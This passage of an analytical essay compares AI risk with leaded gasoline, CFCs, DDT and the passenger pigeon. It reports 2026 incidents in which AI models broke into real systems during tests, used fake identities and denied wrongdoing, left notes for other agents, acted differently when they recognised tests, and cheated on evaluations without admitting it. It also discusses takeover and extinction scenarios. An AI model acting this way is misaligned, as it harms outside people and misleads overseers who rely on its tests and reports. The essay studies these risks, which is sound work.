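In other respects, released model weights are worse than CFCs. CFCs slowly break down, and ending production limits the total amount, whereas weights do not decay and anyone can copy them for almost nothing. The number of copies is also a poor measure of the harm, since one copy in the hands of a skilled criminal could do more damage than a million on hobbyists' computers. And a model running on a private computer emits nothing that a monitoring station in the next country could detect.

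### Dependence on AI

Entrenchment can make even a hosted model hard to withdraw. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but it was a poor substitute for these users, who valued GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The protests delayed the withdrawal by six months, a much shorter delay than for leaded gasoline.

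Businesses may stay dependent for longer. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were building on Chinese models with published weights because they were cheap and easy to customize. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

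The chairs were arguing for restrictions, and "years" is a prediction rather than a measurement. A company can sometimes switch to another model by changing a few lines of code, but it then has to retest its products and loses any extra training it gave the old model. A few years seems plausible for a large company that uses a model in many places.

The substitute for one AI model is usually another AI model. Switching would help if the problem were a flaw in a particular model or distrust of its maker, but not if all advanced models shared the harm. Similarly, replacing CFCs with HFCs protected the ozone layer but did not solve the climate problem, because both are greenhouse gases.

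By Collingridge's standards, a model is fairly flexible, but the data centers that run it are not, because they are large, expensive and specialized. He also described a "hedging circle" in which electricity planners built power stations to meet the demand they expected, and consumers then adjusted to use the extra supply. AI companies that build far ahead of demand could create dependence in the same way.

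AI companies could also resist more strongly than DuPont did. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, but AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes them more like Ethyl, which depended on lead and defended it for decades.

Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI suggests how hard it can be to overrule people with a stake in such a company. In November 2023 the board, which had full legal authority over who ran the company, dismissed him over a breakdown of trust. More than 90 percent of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The parallel is loose, because the board was not trying to withdraw a product.

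## Agency: chemicals that cannot act and AI systems that can

Companies resisted the withdrawal of leaded gasoline and users protested the loss of GPT-4o, but neither product did anything to stay in use. A future AI system might act to stay in use, because AI systems can have agency, the ability to choose actions toward a goal in response to circumstances.

CFCs behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them. When Joseph Farman got low ozone readings over Antarctica, he suspected his instrument, but he did not have to consider whether the ozone had changed in response to being observed.

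Insects come a little closer to agency than chemicals do. Spraying DDT made the targeted mosquito populations more resistant, because susceptible mosquitoes died and resistant ones bred. But the mosquitoes did not choose to become resistant, and they did not hide their resistance when researchers tested them.

### Who acted in the historical cases

The agents in the four cases were firms, hunters and governments, and they responded to scrutiny. Ethyl, for example, got the right to approve drafts of the government's report on leaded exhaust. Some producers of CFC-11 kept making it after the ban and left it out of the official figures.

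The CFC-11 case shows how a hazard with no agency of its own can be easier to detect. The producers could hide their output from inspectors but not keep the gas from drifting to measuring stations in South Korea and Japan.

Many AI risks also require only human agency. A criminal can use a model to commit fraud, and a hospital can rely on a sepsis tool that misses most cases. In both examples the AI is a product, as tetraethyl lead (TEL) was, and people decide how to use it. Other risks require the system to act on its own, for example by breaking into a computer that nobody meant it to access.

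*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups scenarios in which nearly everyone dies according to who intends the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. In its example for states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate when an enemy crosses certain lines, and the retaliation escalates into a war that kills almost everyone. If AI will never want to kill anyone, that rules out only one of the five categories.

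An AI system can have agency without intending harm. It can cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a task, and most of the evidence so far is of this kind of harm.

### Break-ins during tests

The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are among the best-documented examples. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target but reached the real internet instead. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

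In its September assessment, Anthropic identified two problems. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish the task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation.

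Anthropic tested this explanation by restarting the model partway through the record and changing the evidence it was given. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly affected what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, given the same computer output without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize a real system, so the model could apparently tell the difference, at least when it had no task to finish.

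The other models behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 realized its target was a real company but assumed the attack was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model first decided it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realized its mistake and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

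These models were agents in the ordinary sense that when one approach failed, they tried another. But Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

The assessment has important limits. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and had told the models to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. The company was also judging its own products, and METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, had not yet reported. Anthropic could not find a single root cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

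### A case that did involve deception

The finding of no concealment covers only those four incidents, not a separate case from July 2026 in which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

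iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the most serious run, the model used fake identities to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code. When another user flagged the code, the model denied any wrongdoing. In a different run, it left instructions for other agents taking the same test. The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In iTnews' account, the model lied to outsiders rather than to the testers, but this still rules out any general claim that these models do not deceive people.

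AISI researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

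The model often argued wrongly that real people were simulated, but never that simulated people were real, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors of both kinds.

Newer models seem to behave better. When Anthropic recreated its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain the improvement. But Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have improved or are just better at noticing tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

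### How well models recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. In each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

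This measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. Anthropic has looked for signs of the latter inside its models while they work. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43 percent of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. As cheema points out, Anthropic reported very little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

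One small experiment suggests that recognizing a test can make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task measured agents' behavior. The same line reduced cheating by the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

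OpenAI found the opposite in a larger study, which compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The purpose the models inferred for the test seems to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they misidentified it as one of resisting malicious instructions. The tests matched the real cases only roughly.

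### Why this weakens "measure, then regulate"

The ozone case seems to teach a simple lesson: measure the hazard, then regulate it. This works if the hazard is the same during the measurement as at other times. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *p* when it thinks a situation is real and at rate *t* when it thinks it is in a test, and that it recognizes a share *q* of tests. Then:

measured rate = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

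For a chemical, *t* equals *p*, so the measurement gives the true rate. If a model had the two rates from the Fable 5.2 experiment, 7 and 34 percent, and recognized 80 percent of tests, its measured rate would be 12.4 percent. Its rate in real use, 34 percent, would be nearly three times as high. If a later version recognized 95 percent of tests, the measured rate would fall to 8.4 percent, and the model would seem to have improved by a third even though its behavior in real use had not changed.

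The example assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. In OpenAI's study, however, in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases, models wrote that they might be undergoing a test.

A regulator could correct for *q* and *t* if both were known, but *t* can be higher or lower than *p*, as the two experiments show, and *q* keeps changing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that one generation of models may spot a test that seemed realistic to the previous generation. This can happen without anyone deliberately building it in, since OpenAI found that its models' reasoning about grading and oversight increased during training meant to improve their abilities.

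This matters because companies already base decisions on such tests. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie a model's release and safeguards to test results, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS. In at least one case, described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. AI systems are also becoming harder to monitor in general, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

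Regulators have already dealt with a hazard that responds to testing. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. OpenAI's comparison with records of real use is a similar remedy, so the lesson from ozone still applies to AI, though less strongly. But people can measure real use only after a model's release, and by then some of the harm may have happened.

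### Instructing, training and questioning

Agency also has advantages for the people trying to control a hazard. Developers can tell an AI system what to do, train it to behave differently and ask it why it did something. Chemists could not change how CFC-12 affected the ozone layer, so they had to replace it with a different molecule.

Instructions clearly have some effect. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had signs that the attack was unauthorized. None of the original instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were off limits, so better instructions might have prevented some of the damage, although Mythos 5 ignored fairly strong hints.

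Training can also help. Anthropic found that adding exercises in good behavior to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The company also trains directly against test recognition. In its written principles for Claude, it asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test, and says it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". If that training succeeded completely, *t* would equal *p* and recognition would no longer distort the results.

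Questioning AI models is less reliable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each and caught all five cheating. When asked, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone. More capable models did not cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that the behavior depends mostly on training. If so, developers have some control over it.

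An AI system's answers about itself can be useful even when they are unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues discovered the mismatch between what Mythos 5 did and what it judged harmful partly by asking it, which no one could have done with CFC-11.

### People in the place of the pigeons

Some writers fear that advanced AI could treat people roughly as people treated the passenger pigeon. The comparison puts AI in the hunters' place, and the argument behind it has four premises:

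1. AI systems become far more capable than people at achieving their aims.
2. They are indifferent to whether people live.
3. They have other uses for the land, energy and materials that people need.
4. People have no effective defense.

If all four claims are true, AI systems would take what people need, and most or all people would die. This would not require the systems to hate people, just as hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon without hating it.

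The pigeon illustrates the first and fourth premises well. Huge colonies had probably protected the birds from other predators for thousands of years, but they made the birds easier to kill for trappers, who were more capable than those predators. Unlike the pigeons, people can see the danger coming and refuse to build the AI that would pose it. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible about a world that already depends on advanced AI than about the world today.

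The pigeon fits the third premise badly. Hunters wanted the birds themselves, whereas an AI system would presumably want people's land or energy. Farmers clearing the pigeons' forests are a closer match, but forest clearing probably did not cause the extinction.

Critics also object directly to the third premise, arguing that a very capable AI could leave people alone and go elsewhere because the sun has vastly more energy than Earth. The usual reply is that the AI could take both the sun's energy and Earth's resources, and would if Earth's resources were worth more than the effort of collecting them. It could also kill everyone without touching the Earth, by capturing most of the sunlight. This reply relies on engineering that nobody knows to be possible.

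### Would an indifferent AI spare us?

People mostly spare the animals that are not in their way. They ignore most plankton and generally swim around jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of those left are alive because someone enjoys having them. An animal's prospects depend on whether it lives where people want to farm or build, so counting all the species that people have not wiped out is a misleading way to argue that an indifferent AI might ignore people too.

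A better version of the objection is that a little concern may be enough. People probably spend more than a billionth of their resources on protecting monkeys, and a billionth of a very advanced AI's resources might keep humanity alive. The argument for extinction therefore holds only if the AI is almost completely indifferent to people. Its defenders answer that even slight concern must have a cause, and that nobody knows how to instill it reliably. Slight concern could also lead to an outcome people would not want, just as dogs are doing well but a wolf of 20,000 years ago would be unlikely to have chosen to become one.

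The AISI experiments are some evidence for the second premise, because a model that attacks despite predicting harm to real people behaves much as an indifferent one would. But the researchers had assigned it the attack, and it showed no sign of pursuing anything beyond that task.

Some relationships between species benefit both. Wolves in Ethiopia hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because they catch more rodents that way. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, but beekeepers also breed the bees, move their hives and take their honey, and would need them much less if a machine could pollinate more cheaply. Perhaps AI systems would find people useful too, but a far more capable AI could probably build something more useful to it than a person. Trappers depended on passenger pigeons for a living and wiped them out anyway, so being useful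 to AI systems may not protect people.

The best objection seems to be that humans are designing the AI's aims. Pigeons had no influence over what hunters wanted, but developers choose what to train a model to do and can test it and try again. The reply is that their control is imprecise. Anthropic did not intend Mythos 5 to reason in a biased way, could not find the root cause, and got no warning from its tests before release. Still, imprecise control is very different from none, and the premise of indifference has to be argued from how training works, because the pigeon provides no evidence about it.

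A species can lose much of its population without going extinct. People have taken most of the habitat of many apes and monkeys, and their numbers have collapsed, but most of those species survive. The passenger pigeon may have been unusually fragile because it needed huge flocks, whereas people can live in small groups almost anywhere. Some people who think an AI takeover could well kill billions still consider human extinction less likely than not.

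One reply is that an AI might have a reason to kill the last human survivors, since people who had built one powerful AI could build a rival to it. This is not very convincing, because other AI systems would probably be more dangerous rivals than a few survivors. Another reply is that it would still be a catastrophe if only a small group survived, with no control over its future. That is true, but it is a reason to fear a takeover rather than to expect extinction.

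The argument also often treats AI as a single agent. If there were many AI systems, they might restrain one another through laws and trade, as people do. But competition among trappers made things worse for the pigeons, because if one trapper spared a bird, another could catch it.

### Extinction as a side effect of industry

Critch and Tsimerman describe a future in which this kind of competition kills everyone, though nobody intends it. They present it as a possibility to avoid rather than a forecast. In the story, businesses hand their correspondence to language models by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots, debate whether they are conscious, and grant them legal rights in more and more places. Some robots eventually hold political office.

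In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost all valuable work. They also become the main customers, so the economy can grow while people get poorer. In more and more regions, farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops. Some regions also become polluted with substances toxic to people but harmless to machines. People protest, but they have little money and are a minority of the electorate. Within a few years after farming ends, most of the remaining people starve.

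The harm in this scenario is an externality, like the pesticide on CORE Econ's imaginary island, but these victims have lost the money and votes they would need to make anyone stop. The scenario also assumes less about AI than the comparison with pigeon hunters does, because no system has to deceive its developers or break a rule. Testing each system for misbehavior could therefore miss the problem completely.

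The story involves some intent, because the machines kill violent protesters "as pests". It also depends on people giving up power in many separate steps, and the later steps would be hard to miss. People would notice almost immediately that food was becoming scarce. Leaded gasoline shows that a society can tolerate a harm for decades after experts warn of it, but people kept their political rights and eventually used them to end its use. For the scenario to end in extinction, people would have to lose that political power before food ran short.

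## Magnitude: from millions of deaths to human extinction

Leaded gasoline, CFCs, DDT and pigeon hunting did serious damage, but none came close to ending humanity. Anyone who argues from these cases to human extinction has to explain why AI would be so much worse.

### The four harms compared

| Case | People | Other species | Earth systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Part of about 0.9 million deaths a year from lead, and lower IQ in generations of children | No known extinction | Lead throughout the northern atmosphere, but no vital process disrupted |
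| CFCs | More skin cancer and eye damage | No known extinction | Thinner ozone worldwide and a hole over Antarctica each spring |
| DDT | Few known deaths, and probably millions of lives saved | No known extinction, but some local bird populations died out | Residues worldwide, but no vital process disrupted |
| Passenger pigeon | None | One extinction | Effect on forests uncertain |

Of the four cases, leaded gasoline probably killed the most people. Even if it had caused every death that the Global Burden of Disease study attributed to lead in 2019, it would have killed only about one person in 8,500 that year. The world had around 140 million births that year and fewer than 60 million deaths from all causes, so even a harm 50 times as deadly would not have stopped the population from growing.

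A harm can kill tens of millions of people a year without leading to extinction. To end humanity, it would have to reach every group of people, including those on remote islands, and they would have to be unable to stop it in time. Of the four cases, CFCs had the most potential to do this, because they damaged the ozone layer, which shields nearly all the world's crops.

### A world without the Montreal Protocol

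Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which governments never restricted CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3 percent a year. That rate is believable, since production of the two main CFCs grew about that fast between 1981 and 1988, and much faster before 1974. At 3 percent a year, factories in 2065 would make about ten times as much as in 1987.

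In the simulation, the world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar ozone holes lasted all year. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics hardly changed until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. Measurements of that layer alone would have shown almost nothing wrong in 2050. The air there was rising faster and cooling, and it eventually became cold enough for the kind of reactions on particles that cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

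Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, used the same growth rate to estimate the damage to plants. In their model without the Protocol, the world's average ozone fell to 90 Dobson units by 2100, compared with 325 with it. The ultraviolet light that harms plants doubled by about 2050 and reached 4.5 times its earlier level by 2100.

The researchers assumed that each 10 percent increase in this light cuts the carbon a plant takes in by 3 percent. Under that assumption, the world's land plants would grow by only 12 billion tons of carbon a year in 2080–2099, instead of 77 billion. Plants and soils would also store much less carbon, leaving more carbon dioxide in the air. The extra carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect of the CFCs would together add about 2.5°C to global warming.

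The estimate for plants is quite uncertain because there is little evidence on how plants respond to so much ultraviolet light, and the model did not let hardier vegetation spread into damaged areas. But when Young and colleagues assumed plants were only a tenth as sensitive, plant growth was still less than half of what it would be with the Protocol.

They do not estimate how many people would have died. Losing more than 80 percent of plant growth would probably have caused the worst famine in history. Some people would probably still have survived, because they could have grown food in greenhouses, where ordinary window glass blocks most of the harmful light.

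The least realistic assumption, which Eos points out, is that people remain unaware that CFCs harm ozone even when the effects become clear in the 2040s. Young and colleagues call the scenario a worst case and think damage to crops would probably have prompted action first. However, a late response would still have left many decades of damage, because CFC-12 stays in the air for about 100 years. Young and colleagues suggest simulating a delayed Protocol, which would give a better idea of the danger people faced.

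### If the industry had used bromine

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought the world had escaped something much worse. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), he said that if the chemical industry had developed compounds based on bromine instead of chlorine, ozone loss would have been catastrophic everywhere and in every season by the 1970s. He made the same point in a later interview, *Paul Crutzen*.

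Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in reservoir compounds that do not attack ozone. *The Ozone Hole* (Crutzen, 2004) lists five conditions that must coincide before that chlorine can cause the Antarctic ozone hole, including extreme cold, returning sunlight and a stable vortex.

Bromine needs much less help. Unlike chlorine, it hardly reacts with methane, and sunlight quickly breaks up the reservoir it forms with nitrogen dioxide, so a large share of it stays active. It can also destroy ozone without ice particles or free oxygen atoms:

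Br + O₃ → BrO + O₂ (twice)

BrO + BrO → 2 Br + O₂

Atom for atom, bromine destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as chlorine.

Crutzen also argued that the loss would have come before chemists had the knowledge and instruments to identify the problem. Before 1974, nobody had thought about the atmospheric effects of releasing chlorine or bromine, and he concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky". He may have been a little too pessimistic about detection, because stations such as Halley Bay had been measuring ozone since the 1950s and someone would presumably have noticed a catastrophic loss. Finding the cause would have been much harder. Even with Molina and Rowland's theory, scientists needed about two years to explain the real ozone hole.

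It is also unclear how close the industry came to choosing bromine. Bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, and many of its compounds break down before they reach the ozone layer. But companies did make some that reach it, including halon 1301, a fire-suppressing gas that airlines still carry.

Counterfactuals like these can show that a much worse outcome was physically possible, but not how likely it was. The simulations assume that nobody reacts, and the bromine case assumes that the industry made a different choice. The bromine case does show that part of the good outcome was luck, because Midgley's team chose chlorine compounds for reasons unrelated to ozone. People's success in coping with CFCs is therefore weak evidence that they would have coped with a more destructive chemical.

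### The Great Oxygenation Event

Some writers on AI look much further back for a precedent for extinction. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. Microbes called cyanobacteria produced it as waste, and it is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it. In the usual account, the cyanobacteria caused a mass extinction simply by growing.

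Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, uses the event somewhat differently in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He defends the often-ridiculed idea of "grey goo", destructive nanobots that copy themselves. He thinks something like grey goo has already happened at least twice, in the origin of life and in the Great Oxygenation Event.

Sulfur isotopes provide strong evidence that oxygen rose. In air without oxygen, ultraviolet light produces an unusual pattern of these isotopes, which ends up in rocks. The pattern is absent from rocks younger than about 2.3 billion years.

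The evidence for a mass extinction is much weaker. Paleontologists recognize later mass extinctions by counting the fossil species that vanish, but microbes from this period left too few identifiable fossils to count. Researchers infer the extinction mostly from the fact that oxygen is poisonous. In 2019 Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues reported chemical signs of a collapse in the productivity of life, but they dated the collapse to the end of the event, about 2 billion years ago. Productivity can also collapse without many species dying out.

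Many microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud, deep sediments and the guts of animals. Oxygen also built up over millions of years, which gave other microbes time to evolve defenses. People would not have that time, and they are a single species with narrow needs. A change that microbes as a group survived could therefore still kill every person.

The event is good evidence that living things can unintentionally transform a whole planet through their waste. This matters for AI if advanced systems could build machines that copy themselves. However, the event gives little support to the idea that such a process can cause a sudden extinction.

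### What limited the historical harms

One limit on the harm from TEL, CFCs and DDT was that factories had to make every gram. Oxygen had no such limit, because the cyanobacteria that made it kept multiplying.

Exposure and sensitivity also varied. The worst ozone loss was over Antarctica, where hardly anyone lives. DDE thinned the eggshells of falcons but barely affected those of chickens. Almost everyone in industrial countries took in lead, but most took in far less than the men at Bayway.

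Unlike passenger pigeons, the people harmed could also study what was happening to them and pass laws against it. Clair Patterson had far more lead in his body than was natural, and he still worked out where it came from.

The harms developed over decades, which made them harder to notice but left time to act once someone had. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the ozone layer was still largely intact.

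### Which limits would hold for AI

Misusing AI to design a virus could remove the limit on dose because a virus, unlike a chemical, makes more of itself in each victim. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a doomsday cult member asking an ASI to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola, passes between people without symptoms and evades known vaccines. Such a virus could spread around the world in weeks or months.

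One such cult was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, which tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the group's sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that ASI would give groups like this the competence they have mostly lacked.

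Nobody knows whether the virus Nielsen describes could exist. Researchers accidentally made a lethal form of mousepox in the early 2000s, and a later version killed even vaccinated mice. He also cites a strain of myxoma virus that kills nearly every European rabbit it infects.

It is hard for a disease to kill every member of a species, though. In 1950 Australia released myxoma virus to get rid of its wild rabbits. The virus killed the great majority at first, but the survivors bred, resistance spread, milder strains took over, and Australia still has wild rabbits. People could also isolate themselves and develop vaccines. An attacker might release several viruses at once, but exposure would be uneven and survivors would respond, so extinction would still be much less likely than a catastrophe that killed billions.

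More of the limits would probably hold in an accident. When Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems, it stopped the tests the same day. An accident of this kind does not prevent people from responding, and it usually affects some places more than others. The exceptions are accidents that start something people cannot stop, such as a nuclear war or the release of an organism that spreads by itself.

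Loss of control is the only one of the three that could remove all four limits. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, could increase the dose if the first attempt failed, search for survivors and interfere with their response. It might also hide its intentions until it was too late to respond. But this would require a system far more capable than today's, pursuing an aim that conflicts with human survival. The historical cases provide no basis for estimating how likely that is.

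### Why past success may not carry over

Nielsen accepts that people have a good record with dangerous technology. Societies mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear. He counts leaded gasoline among the difficult cases, but says that for each of these there are thousands of innovations whose early problems institutions largely overcame. He expects that dealing with problems as they appear will work well for AI in the short term.

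Nielsen's doubt concerns the longer term. Skeptics reply that people can handle AI as they handled the ozone hole, by fixing smaller problems along the way. He answers that this works only if AI's capabilities improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and was speaking as an expert in explosives.

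He warns of a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He believes that scientific progress will probably lead to one eventually, and that ASI would make this happen sooner.

For this reason he thinks the debate focuses too much on whether AI will escape human control. An obedient ASI could be just as dangerous in the hands of a cult or a dictator. Safeguards on individual systems would not solve the problem either, because people can remove them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining a model with published weights to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

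One good objection is that science depends on experiments and observations, some of which take a long time however intelligent the researcher is. Nielsen accepts that some of these bottlenecks will remain, but expects ASI to remove many of them. A second good objection is that defenders will have ASI too. Nielsen replies that defense can be much harder than attack, and gives nuclear weapons as an example. He is right about nuclear weapons, but this does not show that attackers would have the advantage with viruses or computer systems.

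His main claim is also hard to test. As Nielsen points out, if people can already describe a path to extinction in detail, finding it does not require superhuman intelligence. So when skeptics ask for a concrete example of what only an ASI could discover, nobody can provide one. This is a fair point, but people could defend a false theory the same way.

The bromine case gives his view some support, because companies could have made the product with ordinary chemistry and nobody suspected its danger to the planet. But a worldwide industry would have needed years to do the damage, whereas a recipe for ruin would have to work for a small group.

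## Frequency: whether disasters of this kind are typical of new technology

An industry that made bromine compounds instead of CFCs might have destroyed much of the ozone layer by the 1970s. This shows that a useful product can be extremely destructive, but not how often useful products turn out that way. Many warnings about AI depend on the frequency, because they use an inductive argument:

1. Useful technologies have repeatedly done large harm that nobody foresaw.
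2. Advanced AI is a useful technology.
3. Advanced AI may well do large harm that nobody foresees.

If one in three useful technologies had done such harm, that would be a very good reason to worry about AI, but if only one in 10,000 had, the argument would add little to what people already know about AI.

The first premise also needs correcting, because only CFCs, of the four cases, fully fit the description of harm "that nobody foresaw". The argument is easier to defend without the words "that nobody foresaw", since leaded gasoline, DDT and the pigeon hunt then count as well.

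### A catalogue of precedents

The fullest version of the argument goes far beyond chemicals. It pairs each of 13 ways in which artificial superintelligence (ASI) could go wrong with similar past events. Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire with a few hundred men is a precedent for a takeover by a small but more capable force. The trading firm Knight Capital's loss in August 2012 is a precedent for systems too fast for people to control. A software error cost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes while its engineers tried to work out what to switch off.

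Leaded gasoline is an example of an externality, as are fossil fuels, antibiotic overuse, microplastics and space debris. AI companies likewise profit from more capable systems, while everyone, including people not yet born, shares the risk of losing control of them. A company that holds back bears the full loss from doing so but gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

This convincingly explains why companies take risks with other people's safety. But the same incentive exists in almost every industry, and most industries have not caused a global disaster.

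A long list of precedents is weak evidence of how often new technologies cause disasters if every case was chosen because it went badly. Pizarro succeeded with a small invading force, but Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. A list of only failed expeditions could make small invading forces look harmless.

### Leaded gasoline as an example of denial

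Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use leaded gasoline for a different purpose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with methods like today's. In a chapter that answers the charge of alarmism, they point out that people have often minimized or ignored catastrophic risks, with examples from leaded gasoline to Chernobyl.

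They attribute this denial partly to money and prestige and partly to optimism. People also find it hard to picture a danger that does not exist yet. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational program at the University of Texas, agrees with them about the psychology but does not judge whether ASI would kill everyone.

Leaded gasoline suits this argument well because experts predicted the harm and the companies dismissed their warnings. The case is a good reason not to trust reassurances from people who profit from a product. However, companies dismiss false warnings too, so a dismissal is not evidence that a warning is true.

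### A base rate from chemicals

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a whole group of cases, including those that went well. In 2020 Zhanyun Wang and colleagues counted more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures that companies had registered for production and use around the world. The Montreal Protocol controls nearly 100 substances, and the Stockholm Convention lists more than 30 chemicals or groups of chemicals. If about 130 of the 350,000 did enough harm to need a global treaty, the base rate is:

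130 ÷ 350,000 ≈ 0.04 percent, or about 1 in 2,700

The treaties are a crude measure of harm. Neither covers tetraethyl lead, so this count misses leaded gasoline. A single entry in the Stockholm Convention can cover a large family of related chemicals, while the Montreal list includes some compounds that companies hardly ever made.

The true rate could be much higher, because scientists have thoroughly tested only a small share of registered chemicals. Companies keep the identities of more than 50,000 of them secret, which makes independent testing almost impossible. Harm can also stay hidden for decades, so anyone doing this calculation in 1973 would have counted CFCs as safe.

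The total of 350,000 also includes many substances that companies make in amounts probably too small to do global harm. In 2004 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, listed about 5,000 chemicals that at least one member produced or imported in quantities above 1,000 metric tons a year. If all 130 restricted substances were on that list, the rate would be about 2.6 percent, 70 times the rate for all 350,000.

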